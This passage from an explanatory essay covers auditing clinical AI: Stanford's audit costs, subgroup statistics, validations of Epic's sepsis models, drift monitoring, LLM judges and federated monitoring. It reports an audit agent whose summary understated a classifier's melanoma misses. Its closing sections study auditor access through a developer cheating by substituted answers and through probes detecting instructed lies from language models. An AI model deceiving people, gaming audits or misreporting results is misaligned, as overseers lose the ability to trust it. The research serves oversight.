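The audit gave less emphasis to the gap between age groups in primary care, although that gap is based on more patients. The Epic model flagged only 2 of the 25 positive patients aged 61 to 80, but 20 of the 34 aged 81 to 100. A clinic that relied on the model would rarely get an alert about a seriously ill 70-year-old.

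The auditors presented the results to the people who would decide whether to use the models, then surveyed them. All ten responses cited overall and subgroup performance as factors that would affect the decision, and nine cited calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed risk. Eight cited poor demographic data as a barrier to routine audits, and five cited lack of access to data. The ten responses came from nine people, all co-authors of the paper, so they are weak evidence of what hospital managers in general would say. The survey did not ask whether the audit had changed any decision.

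### Where the hours went

Lu and colleagues put the cost at 115 person-hours over 8 to 10 months. Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist and a co-author, gave the same figure for auditing two models in Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run*. But 115 hours is the average for one setting, and the three settings together took 344:

| Task (person-hours) | Primary care | Cancer wards | Hospital medicine |
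|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating the sample size | 25 | 10 | 10 |
| Extracting Epic's predictions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ethics approval | 9 | – | – |
| Asking clinicians for labels | 25 | – | 22 |
| Arranging chocolates as a reward | 26 | – | 22 |
| Clinicians' answers | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Recording the answers | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Processing and analysing data | 41 | 58 | 44 |
| Presenting the results | 1 | 2 | 1 |
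| Survey | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Total as reported | 145 | 88 | 111 |

The rows for the two hospital settings add up to slightly more than the reported totals (89 and 118 hours).

The clinicians spent 21 hours answering, or 6 percent of the total. In primary care and hospital medicine, the team spent 48 hours arranging the chocolates and the clinicians spent 13 hours answering. Processing and analysis took 143 hours, more than any other task.

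The number of models made little difference to how long the audit took, because one set of labels can serve any number of models that predict the same thing. Primary care took the longest, although the auditors tested only one model there. The size of the models hardly mattered either. Stanford's model has almost 300 times as many inputs as Epic's, but the auditors only had to compare its predictions with the labels.

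The 115 hours of work would take one person about three weeks at 40 hours a week, so most of the 8 to 10 months was spent waiting. Ethics approval took 9 hours of work spread over more than five weeks. The two doctors on the cancer wards took seven months to do 8 hours of labelling because they labelled patients only when they were on duty. Lu and colleagues expect that a hospital with established procedures could finish in a few weeks. They also estimate that 40 of the 115 hours were spent reworking code and slides, so a repeat might take 75 hours.

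### A hundred models

These hours supply the missing number in the formula for checking effort. If a hospital group audited 100 models in pairs, at 115 hours a pair, one round would take 5,750 hours, or about three full-time posts for a year. That is a low estimate, since it assumes that each pair runs in only one setting:

| Assumption | Hours per pair | Hours for 100 models | Full-time posts |
|---|---|---|---|
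| One setting, no reworking | 75 | 3,750 | 2 |
| One setting | 115 | 5,750 | 3 |
| Three settings, no reworking | 224 | 11,200 | 6 |
| Three settings | 344 | 17,200 | 9 |

If an hour of staff time costs 100 dollars, the last three rows come to between 0.6 and 1.7 million dollars a round. A hospital system with billions of dollars in revenue could pay that, especially if it charged the cost to the programmes that use the models, as Lu and colleagues propose. A small hospital with ten models would need less than one full-time employee, but that person would have to understand statistics, medical records and the hospital's software. Robert Califf, then head of the US Food and Drug Administration, said he did not believe any American health system could validate an algorithm in clinical use. The Stanford audit suggests he was too pessimistic about the labour, though it compared the models with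 clinicians' expectations, not with actual deaths.

The hours don't include setting up data systems. Stanford already kept its patient data in a standard format and had a daily feed of who was in hospital, and a hospital without these would have to build them first. The hours also don't include correcting any faults or checking the models again later. Scientific American reports that a similar model at the University of Pennsylvania became 7 percentage points worse at predicting deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic and failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation.

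Labels for other kinds of model may also take much longer to produce. If a clinician takes 15 minutes to check a language model's summary of a patient's history, checking 400 summaries takes 100 hours, compared with about 7 hours to answer the surprise question 400 times.

### Too few patients in each group

More staff can't solve the shortage of patients in small subgroups. Lu and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 176 labels in primary care, 66 in hospital medicine and 19 on the cancer wards. Those numbers were enough to roughly estimate each model's overall calibration, but not its sensitivity in a subgroup.

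To estimate a sensitivity p to within a margin m, with 95 percent confidence, an auditor needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

true cases. For a sensitivity near 50 percent and a margin of 5 percentage points, n is 384. Patients without the condition don't count towards this number, since sensitivity concerns only those who have it. If the subgroup makes up 1 percent of patients and the condition affects 5 percent of them, the auditor needs

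384 / (0.01 × 0.05) = 768,000 patients

A margin of 10 points would reduce this to 192,000. On Stanford's cancer wards, where positive cases are much more common, the same two doctors would need about 17 years to collect 384 cases among Hispanic men with race "Other".

Auditors can save labour by labelling only patients from the subgroup. At one minute per patient, labelling all 768,000 patients would take 12,800 hours, while labelling the 7,680 in the subgroup would take 128 hours. But the hospital must still have treated at least 7,680 patients from the subgroup.

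Comparing two groups takes even more data than measuring one. In simulations for *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical risk models, a test detected a 5-point gap in error rates 73 percent of the time with 8,000 patients per group, but only 9 percent of the time with 500. None of the 78 subgroups in the accompanying benchmark had as many as 8,000 patients, and the median had 308. *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025) reports that one model for heart scans seemed to work better for white patients than for Black or Asian patients, but the samples were too small to confirm it.

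Better statistics help a little. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox, switches to a different formula for groups of 50 or fewer because a standard one gives unreliable intervals. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) suggests larger samples or shrinkage, which pulls a small group's result towards the average. If an auditor gave the ward's overall sensitivity the weight of ten extra cases, the estimated sensitivity for the 13 missed cases would rise from 0 to 12 percent. Shrinkage makes false alarms less likely but can hide a real fault.

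### When attributes are combined

The groups shrink quickly as auditors combine attributes. In Stanford's primary care data, combining race and ethnicity with sex split 338 patients into 18 groups, 12 of which had fewer than ten people. Splitting the 11 recorded combinations of race and ethnicity by both sex and ten age bands would allow 220 groups, with an average of 1.5 patients each.

Ignoring combinations of attributes can hide unfairness, though. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe a population split equally among black men, black women, white men and white women, in which a model flags every black man and every white woman but no one else. The model flags half of each sex and half of each race, so it looks fair by either attribute alone.

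With d yes-or-no attributes there are 2ᵈ such groups, or 1,024 for ten attributes. Kearns and colleagues asked whether an algorithm could find the worst-treated group without checking them all. They proved that this task is equivalent to a known learning problem. If a model flags some group unusually often, membership of that group helps to predict who gets flagged, and any rule that predicts the flags from people's attributes picks out a group that the model treats differently. Learning even simple rules, such as "female and over 65 and uninsured", is hard in the worst case. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm is therefore guaranteed to complete every audit of this kind in polynomial time.

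The same equivalence gives auditors a practical method, because ordinary learning techniques often work well on real data. To look for unfair false positives, Kearns and colleagues take the people who should not have been flagged and fit a linear regression that predicts the model's decisions from their protected attributes. The people with unusually high or low predictions form a suspect group, and the auditor can measure that group's false-positive rate. The method is fast, but it can miss an unfairly treated group.

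The researchers tried the method on a model that predicted which of 1,994 American communities had high rates of violent crime, using 18 attributes related mainly to race. They repeatedly searched for the worst-treated group and retrained the model to treat it better, which produced a range of models. The most accurate had an error rate of about 12 percent, while one in which the search found no unfairness had an error rate of 21 percent. *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018), by the same researchers, tested the method on four data sets. The method usually settled on a solution quickly, and models trained to be fair on single attributes often remained unfair to groups defined by several attributes together. Both studies measured fairness on the training data, so the models might do worse on new cases.

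Their measure of unfairness multiplies the gap in error rates by the group's share of the data, which means that it can overlook small groups. Applied to missed cases on Stanford's cancer wards, it gives

(13 / 150) × 0.27 = 0.023

for the Hispanic men. The same gap in a group a tenth of the size would score 0.0023, and an auditor who tolerated anything below 0.01 would pass it.

This weighting also explains why Kearns and colleagues consider computing a bigger obstacle than data. Testing many groups at once requires only moderately more data. A standard correction for testing 1,000 groups raises the number of cases needed in each group from 384 to about 1,650. It is harder to find that many cases in a small group, but their measure largely avoids this problem by giving small groups little weight.

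For a hospital that cares about small groups, the shortage of patients matters more than the hardness result. A computer can quickly check 220 groups, or even the 262,144 that 18 yes-or-no attributes define, but most of the larger set would contain no patients. Hospitals that use the same model could pool their data, but the pooled result might hide poor performance at one hospital.

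## Checking one vendor's models across hundreds of hospitals

Many hospitals use models from the same vendor. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 53 percent of American hospitals kept their patient records in Epic's software in 2025. Epic, which also made the End-of-Life Index in the Stanford audit, offers its customers models that predict sepsis, sudden deterioration, readmission and missed appointments. It trains them on data from a few hospitals, so every other hospital has to check how well they work on its own patients.

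### The first sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can make the organs fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic released a model that gives each inpatient a sepsis score every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported that the model's area under the curve (AUC) was between 0.76 and 0.83. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, 1 is perfect, and the result does not depend on any threshold. The Stanford auditors used the same measure to compare their two models.

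University of Michigan researchers tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations and measured an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). The model raised an alert in 6,971 hospitalisations, or 18 percent, yet it missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67 percent. It caught the other 843, about one for every eight patients it flagged. Doctors had already given most of those 843 patients timely antibiotics. Only 183 had not received them promptly, or one for every 38 patients it flagged.

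The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes largely from how each side defined sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could score well by recognising that a doctor already suspected sepsis, which does not help the doctor. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh considered Epic's definition too imprecise to be meaningful to a hospital or its patients, though he did not call its analysis wrong.

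### Five models at many sites

A result from one hospital could be due to chance. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) searched for every independent test of an Epic model published between January 2018 and August 2025. They found 22 studies with data on about 2.3 million patients. For each of the five models with more than one study, they averaged the AUCs using a random-effects method, which allows true performance to differ between sites.

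| Model | Results | Average AUC | Lowest and highest | Epic's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration | 15 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 | 0.80 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 11 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 | 0.76–0.83 |
| Unplanned readmission | 7 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 | 0.73 |
| End of life | 3 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 | 0.89 |
| Missed appointments | 2 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 | 0.77 |

The deterioration model performed about as well as Epic had reported. So did a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, though only one study had tested it. The sepsis and end-of-life models did much worse. Patel and colleagues suspect the true averages may be lower still, because hospitals with poor results may be less likely to publish them.

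For all five models, they attribute at least 93 percent of the variation between results to real differences and not to chance. With tens of thousands of patients per site, chance produces very little variation, so even modest real differences can result in a percentage this high. The range of results is more informative, though unusual patients explain some of the extremes. The 0.51 for readmission comes from 467 people receiving antibiotics at home, and the 0.63 for deterioration comes from 500 people with COVID-19.

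Even hospitals in the same organisation got very different results. One study tested the deterioration model at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system and measured AUCs from 0.72 to 0.85. Another tested the sepsis model at nine hospitals in one network and measured 0.54 to 0.72. The two lowest scores were at the hospitals where sepsis was most common. A health system that tests a model at its main hospital therefore can't assume the result holds for the others.

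The same alert threshold also performs differently in different places. At a score of 45, the end-of-life model had a sensitivity of 63 percent and a specificity of 70 percent among patients with advanced cancer at Stanford. Among people aged 65 or older in the south-eastern United States, its sensitivity was 23 percent and its specificity 98 percent.

The work comes from the number of hospitals to check, not the size of the models. The first sepsis model is a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model, and its successor is a set of decision trees with 66 inputs. The newer model runs in 731 hospitals. If each check took 115 hours, the average for one setting in the Stanford audit, a single round would take about 84,000 hours, or a year's work for 44 full-time staff.

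### A second version, tuned to each hospital

Epic released the second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Hospitals can tune it on data from their own past patients, and antibiotic use no longer signals to the model that clinicians already suspect sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had tuned it.

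| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60 percent of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The first version had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients, so the new version is better. But the hospitals still need very different thresholds. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60 percent of its cases.

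The model's scores are unreliable in the first hour if no blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis during that time (last row of the table). At Michigan, these patients made up 30 of every 100 sepsis cases. The model could catch 60 percent of the other 70, or 42 of the original 100.

Counting by patient also makes the alerts look more accurate than they seem to a nurse. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version without local tuning at three hospitals near Boston. When they used only each patient's highest score, the AUC was 0.86 and there were six false alerts for every true one. When they judged each hour's score by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every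 true one. Muting alerts for eight hours after each one is a common remedy for too many alerts, but it can silence a true alert that follows a false one. In this study, it reduced the AUC to 0.53.

The tuned versions did better on a similar measure. Wong and colleagues obtained AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours, though staff would still have to assess 21 to 35 alerts to find one case. The two studies counted differently, so the difference in their results doesn't measure the benefit of tuning.

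The definition of sepsis can matter as much as the choice of hospital. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a tuned copy of the model silently at nine Massachusetts hospitals and compared its scores with three official definitions of sepsis. The same scores for the same patients gave AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94, depending on the definition. Under the definition used to train the model, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before a doctor ordered a lactate test. That order is often the first sign that someone suspects sepsis.

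Local tuning also requires a lot of data, which small hospitals are slow to collect. Epic recommends using at least 35,000 hospital or emergency visits, and Dutta and colleagues used about 250,000. The two smallest rural hospitals in their study had 11,215 visits between them in five and a half months, so a hospital of that size would need almost three years to reach 35,000. By then, its oldest data might no longer describe its patients. It could use a larger neighbour's version instead, but would then have to check whether that version suits it.

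Tuning gives the hospitals a better model, but it also makes evidence harder to share. Once 95 organisations have each trained their own version, a test at one of them provides weaker evidence about the other 94.

### How many hospitals check

Most American hospitals that use predictive models report some checking. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, analysed a national survey of hospitals from 2023 and 2024. Among hospitals with such models, the share that had evaluated the accuracy of all or most of them rose from 62.6 percent in 2023 to 70.7 percent in 2024, and the share that had looked for bias rose from 45 to 56.9 percent. In 2024, 58.1 percent evaluated or monitored models after deployment.

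These answers usually come from a hospital's chief information officer, and a "yes" could mean anything from a thorough local study to a quick read of the vendor's brochure. The share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1 percent in 2023 to 16.8 percent in 2024.

Small, rural and independent hospitals are less likely to use models. Among independent hospitals, 40 percent used any, compared with 88 percent of those in a health system. Among hospitals with fewer than 100 beds, 65 percent did, compared with 94 percent of those with at least 400. These figures cover only use, but the hospitals that lag probably also have the fewest people who could check a model after adopting it.

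There is also much more AI to check than before. Richwine and colleagues found that 81 percent of hospitals used some form of AI in 2025. The share using generative AI, which mostly means language models, more than doubled in a year to 77 percent. The most common use was software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. Hospitals that used AI reported an average of 9.4 of the 16 uses listed in the survey.

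Government approval covers only part of this work. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said in January 2025 that it had authorised more than 1,000 AI-enabled medical devices. Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026), in *From Algorithm to Bedside*, cite an analysis in which most such devices were authorised on the basis of retrospective studies at a single site. Because Epic's models vary so much between hospitals in one network, a study at one site is weak evidence for a whole country. Much medical AI also falls outside the FDA's usual oversight.

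### Looking after a collection of models

A hospital can validate every model it buys and still lose control of them later. Besides auditing the models, it has to manage them for as long as they are in use. Someone has to know which models are running, notice when one gets worse, and have the authority to stop it.

Checking starts with an inventory of the models in use. Purchased models are fairly easy to list, but a doctor can now set up a language model for a new task by writing a prompt, without telling anyone. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, suggest rewarding staff who report such uses, for instance by building those uses into the hospital's record system. A ban would probably lead staff to hide them.

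Each entry needs a named owner. Without one, according to Abdelqader and colleagues, vendors disclaim responsibility in their terms of service, hospitals point to the vendor's certificates, and the doctor who signs the order is left responsible. The owner should be able to find out why a model has got worse and know whom to tell before switching it off.

The inventory also has to record versions. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still running Epic's first sepsis model, so "we use the Epic sepsis model" could refer to either of two programs with very different accuracy. For a tuned model, the record should include the training data, the date and the alert threshold. Language models are harder to track because the vendor may change the weights without the hospital knowing.

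Drift is hard to detect because outcomes arrive late. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four models at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody changed the models or their thresholds during that time. The three figures in each of the last two columns are for validation before deployment, the first six months of use, and the period after that.

| Model predicts | Outcome known after | AUC | Calibration slope |
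|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration | 1–3 days | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 3–14 days | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| A diagnosis | 2–8 weeks | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Harm within 30 days of a scan | 7–30 days | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower one means the predictions are too extreme. By itself, a slope of 0.71 would mean that patients with a predicted risk of 90 percent had an actual risk of about 83 percent, and those with a predicted risk of 10 percent had an actual risk of about 17 percent. In the first six months, the deterioration and sepsis models still ranked patients almost as well as before, but their probabilities were already off, so a hospital that tracked only the AUC would have noticed the problem late.

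Kopanitsa found that calibration got worse as more values, such as recent vital signs or laboratory results, were missing or late when the model ran. Changes in patients' age and sex mattered little. A program can count missing values every day without waiting for outcomes, so this is a very easy way to get an earlier warning. The evidence comes from only four models in one organisation, though, and doesn't prove that missing data caused the decline. Successful alerts can also make a model look worse, because an alert counts as a false alarm if staff respond to it and keep the patient out of intensive care.

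Finally, the hospital needs a way to switch a model off, which requires more than a technical control. Wong and colleagues wanted to test both sepsis models silently side by side, but the four health systems depended on the alerts for patient care. Instead, the old model kept running in the background after the new one took over, a useful precaution when replacing any model. Kellogg and colleagues add that staff can lose skills they no longer practise, and recommend that staff regularly do important tasks without AI.

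### Pooling tasks that share a language model

A hospital may use one language model for dozens of tasks, and checking each task separately multiplies the work. Kellogg and colleagues propose monitoring the model's capabilities instead, such as summarising, translating or extracting facts. Tasks that depend on the same capability of the same model are likely to fail in the same way, so a hospital can combine their error reports.

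Their main example is a hospital that uses a language model to summarise hospital stays, draft notes from consultations and write discharge instructions. In each task, the model occasionally leaves out something important. They give no figures, but suppose reviewers read 200 outputs from each task every month and normally find omissions in 2 percent of them, or four per task. One month they find eight in each. Chance alone would produce eight or more in a given task about 5 percent of the time, so a hospital that watches many tasks would regularly see a count that high in one of them and dismiss it. Pooling the three tasks gives 24 omissions where 12 were expected, which chance would produce less than 0.2 percent of the time.

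Pooling the errors also makes their cause easier to find. In the example, omissions occur when the input exceeds a certain length. If 18 of the 24 came from the 60 longest inputs, the error rate would be 30 percent for those and about 1 percent for the rest. Staff could then fix the problem in all three tasks by adding a step that shortens long records before they are passed to the model.

Pooling can also hide a fault. Suppose only the discharge instructions get worse, with ten omissions, while the other two tasks stay at four each. Ten or more omissions would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time, so a separate check would raise an alarm. A pooled total of 18 or more would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time, so a pooled check might not raise one. A hospital should keep the separate counts too, which takes almost no extra work once it has the data. Kellogg and colleagues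 would still monitor the riskiest uses individually, such as a model that recommends treatment without a doctor's review. They don't regard monitoring as a substitute for testing each use before it starts.

Reading the outputs is the larger cost. Kellogg and colleagues suggest that a second language model, a judge, screen them all and that people review the ones it flags. But the judge also makes mistakes. Suppose 20 of 1,000 summaries have an omission, and the judge catches 18 of them but also flags 5 percent of the good summaries. It would then flag 67 summaries, 49 of them wrongly. Counting every flag as an error would give an error rate of 6.7 percent instead of 2. If a new version of the judge flagged 7 percent of good summaries, the apparent error rate would rise to almost 9 percent without any change in the summaries.

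People who read only the flagged summaries will find the false alarms but not the two omissions the judge missed. To find those, they would have to sample the other 933 summaries, and a sample of 300 would contain fewer than one omission on average. Reading that sample at 15 minutes per summary would take 75 hours and yield very little information. Deleting facts from good summaries on purpose and counting how often the judge flags them would take less time, although artificial omissions may be easier to detect than real ones. A judge from the same family as the model it checks may also miss the same things that model does.

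Kellogg and colleagues acknowledge that people need to check the judge regularly, and that the computing and staff may cost more than small hospitals can afford. They suggest that these hospitals use basic safety filters and manually review a sample of summaries. The design is plausible, but they haven't yet shown that it saves work in a real hospital.

### An audit for fifty cents

The second way to save labour is to have an AI agent carry out the audit. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) describes ModelAuditor, an agent that tests medical image classifiers. An audit takes 5 to 10 minutes on a laptop and costs less than 50 US cents in fees for the language model that runs it.

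The user supplies the classifier and a set of labelled images, and answers questions about where the classifier will be used. Two copies of the language model then debate which measures of performance matter and which changes the images are likely to undergo. They choose from a catalogue of 22 changes, including different lighting, blur, rotation and file compression. The program applies the chosen changes to a sample of the images, runs the classifier on them, and writes a report on what went wrong and how to retrain the classifier.

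Kuhn and Buettner tried the agent on a prize-winning melanoma classifier, telling it that rural clinics would use the classifier with smartphone cameras. A modest change in brightness reduced the classifier's sensitivity from 59 to 47 percent. The classifier also did worse when the mole was off-centre or not close up. These predictions were sensible, since the classifier's AUC fell by more than 15 percent on a separate collection of less tidy photographs. In tests on tissue slides, chest X-rays and skin images, retraining on the agent's advice recovered only 15 to 25 percent of the performance lost in new settings.

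The agent's report also shows why someone should check it. In its plain-language summary, the agent warned that in typical clinic lighting the model "would miss every third melanoma", but at a sensitivity of 47 percent it would miss more than half. A doctor who read only the summary would have thought the classifier considerably safer than the agent's measurements implied.

ModelAuditor can't examine Epic's models because it handles only images, but a similar agent might work for them. It could delete or delay laboratory results and measure how well a sepsis model still performs, and Kopanitsa's findings suggest that this would be a realistic test. Kuhn and Buettner point out that simulated changes reveal only the weaknesses someone thought to simulate, and they also recommend continuous monitoring. Such an agent also can't tell whether nurses respond to alerts.

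Comparing ModelAuditor's 50 cents with Stanford's 115 hours is misleading. ModelAuditor automates much of the analysis, but the 50 cents doesn't include the cost of the labelled images that the tool needs from the start.

### Sharing results without sharing patients

In federated monitoring, each hospital analyses its own data and sends only totals to a central dashboard. Hospitals with the same model could then tell a local problem from a general one. If the alert rate jumped everywhere on the same day, they would first suspect the vendor's latest update. If it jumped at only one hospital, staff there could check for a broken data feed.

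Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested a monitoring platform at two trusts of Britain's National Health Service, with two commercial programs that read chest X-rays. Some of the team work for Newton's Tree, which makes the platform. They used 1,462 old X-rays to simulate normal use. The platform looked for unusual images and for changes in how often each program reported a finding and how often doctors and radiographers agreed with it.

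To detect changes in the findings, they used a running total called a cumulative sum. Suppose a program normally reports a certain finding in 10 percent of X-rays, and the hospital wants to know if the odds of a report have doubled, which would raise the rate to about 18 percent. After each X-ray, the total changes by

ln(0.18/0.10) ≈ +0.6 if the program reports the finding
ln(0.82/0.90) ≈ −0.1 if it doesn't

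and in the usual form of the method it never drops below zero. At the normal rate, 100 X-rays would add 6 and subtract about 9, so the total stays near zero. At the higher rate they would add about 11 and subtract 8, so the total climbs until it crosses a limit and sets off an alarm. Luis and colleagues also adjusted the expected rate for each patient's age and sex.

The method is fast and cheap because it needs no diagnosis from a doctor, but without one, an alarm shows only that something has changed. More reports of pneumonia could mean that the program has got worse or that winter has come. Luis and colleagues got four alarms, some of which may have been false. They ran a separate chart for every finding, program and direction of change, and set each chart's limit to allow a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. At that rate, 40 charts would produce an average of two false alarms.

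The figures on agreement are just as ambiguous. In the team's statistical model, readers' agreement with the programs at one trust rose from about 70 percent to about 83 percent over ten sessions. Without the correct diagnoses, nobody can tell whether the readers learned to trust good software or stopped looking carefully.

The trial also lost raw data from the second trust, because the platform deleted it after 30 days and the team extracted it too late. The team could analyse the images and findings at only one trust, so they never compared the two. Outcomes can take up to eight weeks to arrive, as they did for one of Kopanitsa's models, so a monitoring system must keep its records for much longer than a month.

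Hospitals can also share evaluations without any special platform. Wong and colleagues ran the same analysis separately in each of their four health systems and combined only the results. If many Epic customers did this, they could add up their counts for small subgroups, such as the 13 missed cases at Stanford, and get a usable estimate without exchanging patient records. They would first need to agree on a definition of sepsis, since Dutta and colleagues found that changing the definition alone can move the AUC from 0.85 to 0.94. Each hospital would also need to report its own figures alongside the total, so that a good average didn't hide a few hospitals where the model fails.

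## What an outside auditor of an AI system needs

A hospital can test a vendor's model on its own patients, but an auditor who works for neither the developer nor the user can examine only what those two agree to provide. Debate about such audits has mostly been about how much access auditors get to the model, from its outputs alone to its activations and weights. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) compares the value of access with that of two other resources: the number of queries an auditor can make and the computing power available to analyse the answers.

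### Curves of equal quality

In the experiments, the human auditor's place is taken by a probe, a small neural network that answers the audit question from what the auditor is allowed to see. If the question is whether a reply is a lie, the researchers collect replies they know to be honest or dishonest, train the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. They repeat this for many combinations of access, queries and probe size, and score each combination.

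Combinations of access and number of queries that give the same score form a curve, like a contour line on a map. If a curve includes both little access with many queries and more access with few queries, an auditor can trade one for the other. If an auditor with little access can't reach that score with any number of queries, only more access will help.

A real auditor couldn't draw these curves, because doing so requires full access to the models and knowing the correct answers in advance. The scores are minimums, since a better probe might score higher with the same resources. "Computing" here means only the number of parameters in the probe, at most 200,000, so the results don't show how much an auditor would gain from other uses of computing, such as running longer tests.

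### Unfair classifiers and altered answers

The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. If a classifier approves 60 percent of one group and 45 percent of the other, the gap is 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 classifiers, each with only 865 parameters, on invented data with five inputs, one of which marked the group. To get a wide range of gaps, they rewarded some classifiers for treating the groups differently and penalised others for it.

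The probe estimated each gap from 4 to 100 queries. Going from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, except with the smallest probes. Using a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, while access to the classifier's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap depends only on the outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough of them. If a classifier approves about half of each group, chance typically shifts a gap estimated by simple counting by 0.5 with two queries per group and by 0.1 with fifty. The auditor can also invent the applicants, because this gap compares predictions with each other, not with outcomes. The Stanford auditors had to find real patients because they wanted to know which predictions were right.

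In the second task, the developer cheats by answering the auditor's query about one applicant with the classifier's response to a similar applicant who gets the opposite decision. The researchers trained 1,500 more small classifiers and queried each up to 1,400 times. They scored the probes by AUC, the measure used in the sepsis studies.

When the auditor had only the yes-or-no decision, the AUC stayed at about 0.50, or chance, regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe. A "yes" is plausible for either applicant, so it doesn't reveal the switch. Averaged over all query numbers and probe sizes, access to the classifier's raw score raised the AUC by 0.08, and its last hidden layer added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first layer added 0.05, probably because it is closest to the input and keeps details of the applicant that later layers lose. When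 the probe had more than the decision, more queries also helped, up to about 100 per classifier.

The value of access also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. The researchers had matched the two applicants so that the classifier was about equally confident in both decisions. When they skipped this step, the substitutes tended to be borderline cases, and the raw score alone exposed the switch almost perfectly. An auditor with a copy of the weights could run each query and compare the answers, but the experiment did not test that level of access.

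### Detecting lies

The third task used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The replies came from Liars' Bench, a published collection of honest and dishonest answers. A user asks whether a simple statement is true, such as that Bishkek is a city, and a separate instruction tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. One model, told to deceive, replied that Bishkek was a traditional Kyrgyz dish. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instruction.

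The probe reached an average AUC of 0.73 with 100 transcripts and 0.90 with 3,000 when it used the reply's text and the probabilities the model gave its words. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised the AUC to 0.92 with 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Five more layers raised the AUC with 3,000 transcripts only to 0.99. At an AUC of 0.90, the probe ranks an honest reply as more suspicious than a lie in one pair out of ten, and at 0.98 in one out of fifty. Making the probe 25 times larger never added more than 0.035 to the AUC with 3,000 transcripts.

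The averages hide large differences between the four models, as these AUCs for the largest probe show:

| Language model | 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layer | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (24 billion) | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma (27 billion) | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama (70 billion) | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen (72 billion) | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |

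For Gemma, the first two columns follow nearly the same curve. An auditor without access to a hidden layer can compensate with 30 times as many transcripts. For Mistral, ten times as many are enough, since 1,000 transcripts without a hidden layer give 0.856. For Qwen, an auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layer still does far worse than one with 100 transcripts and a single layer. A rule based on Gemma would therefore give an auditor of Qwen too little access. Access helped more with the two larger models, but four models are too few to establish a pattern.

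Auditing the two larger models took several times as much computing as auditing the two smaller ones, though the amounts were modest. Recording activations on about 5,000 transcripts took 13 minutes of processor time for Mistral and 72 minutes for Llama.

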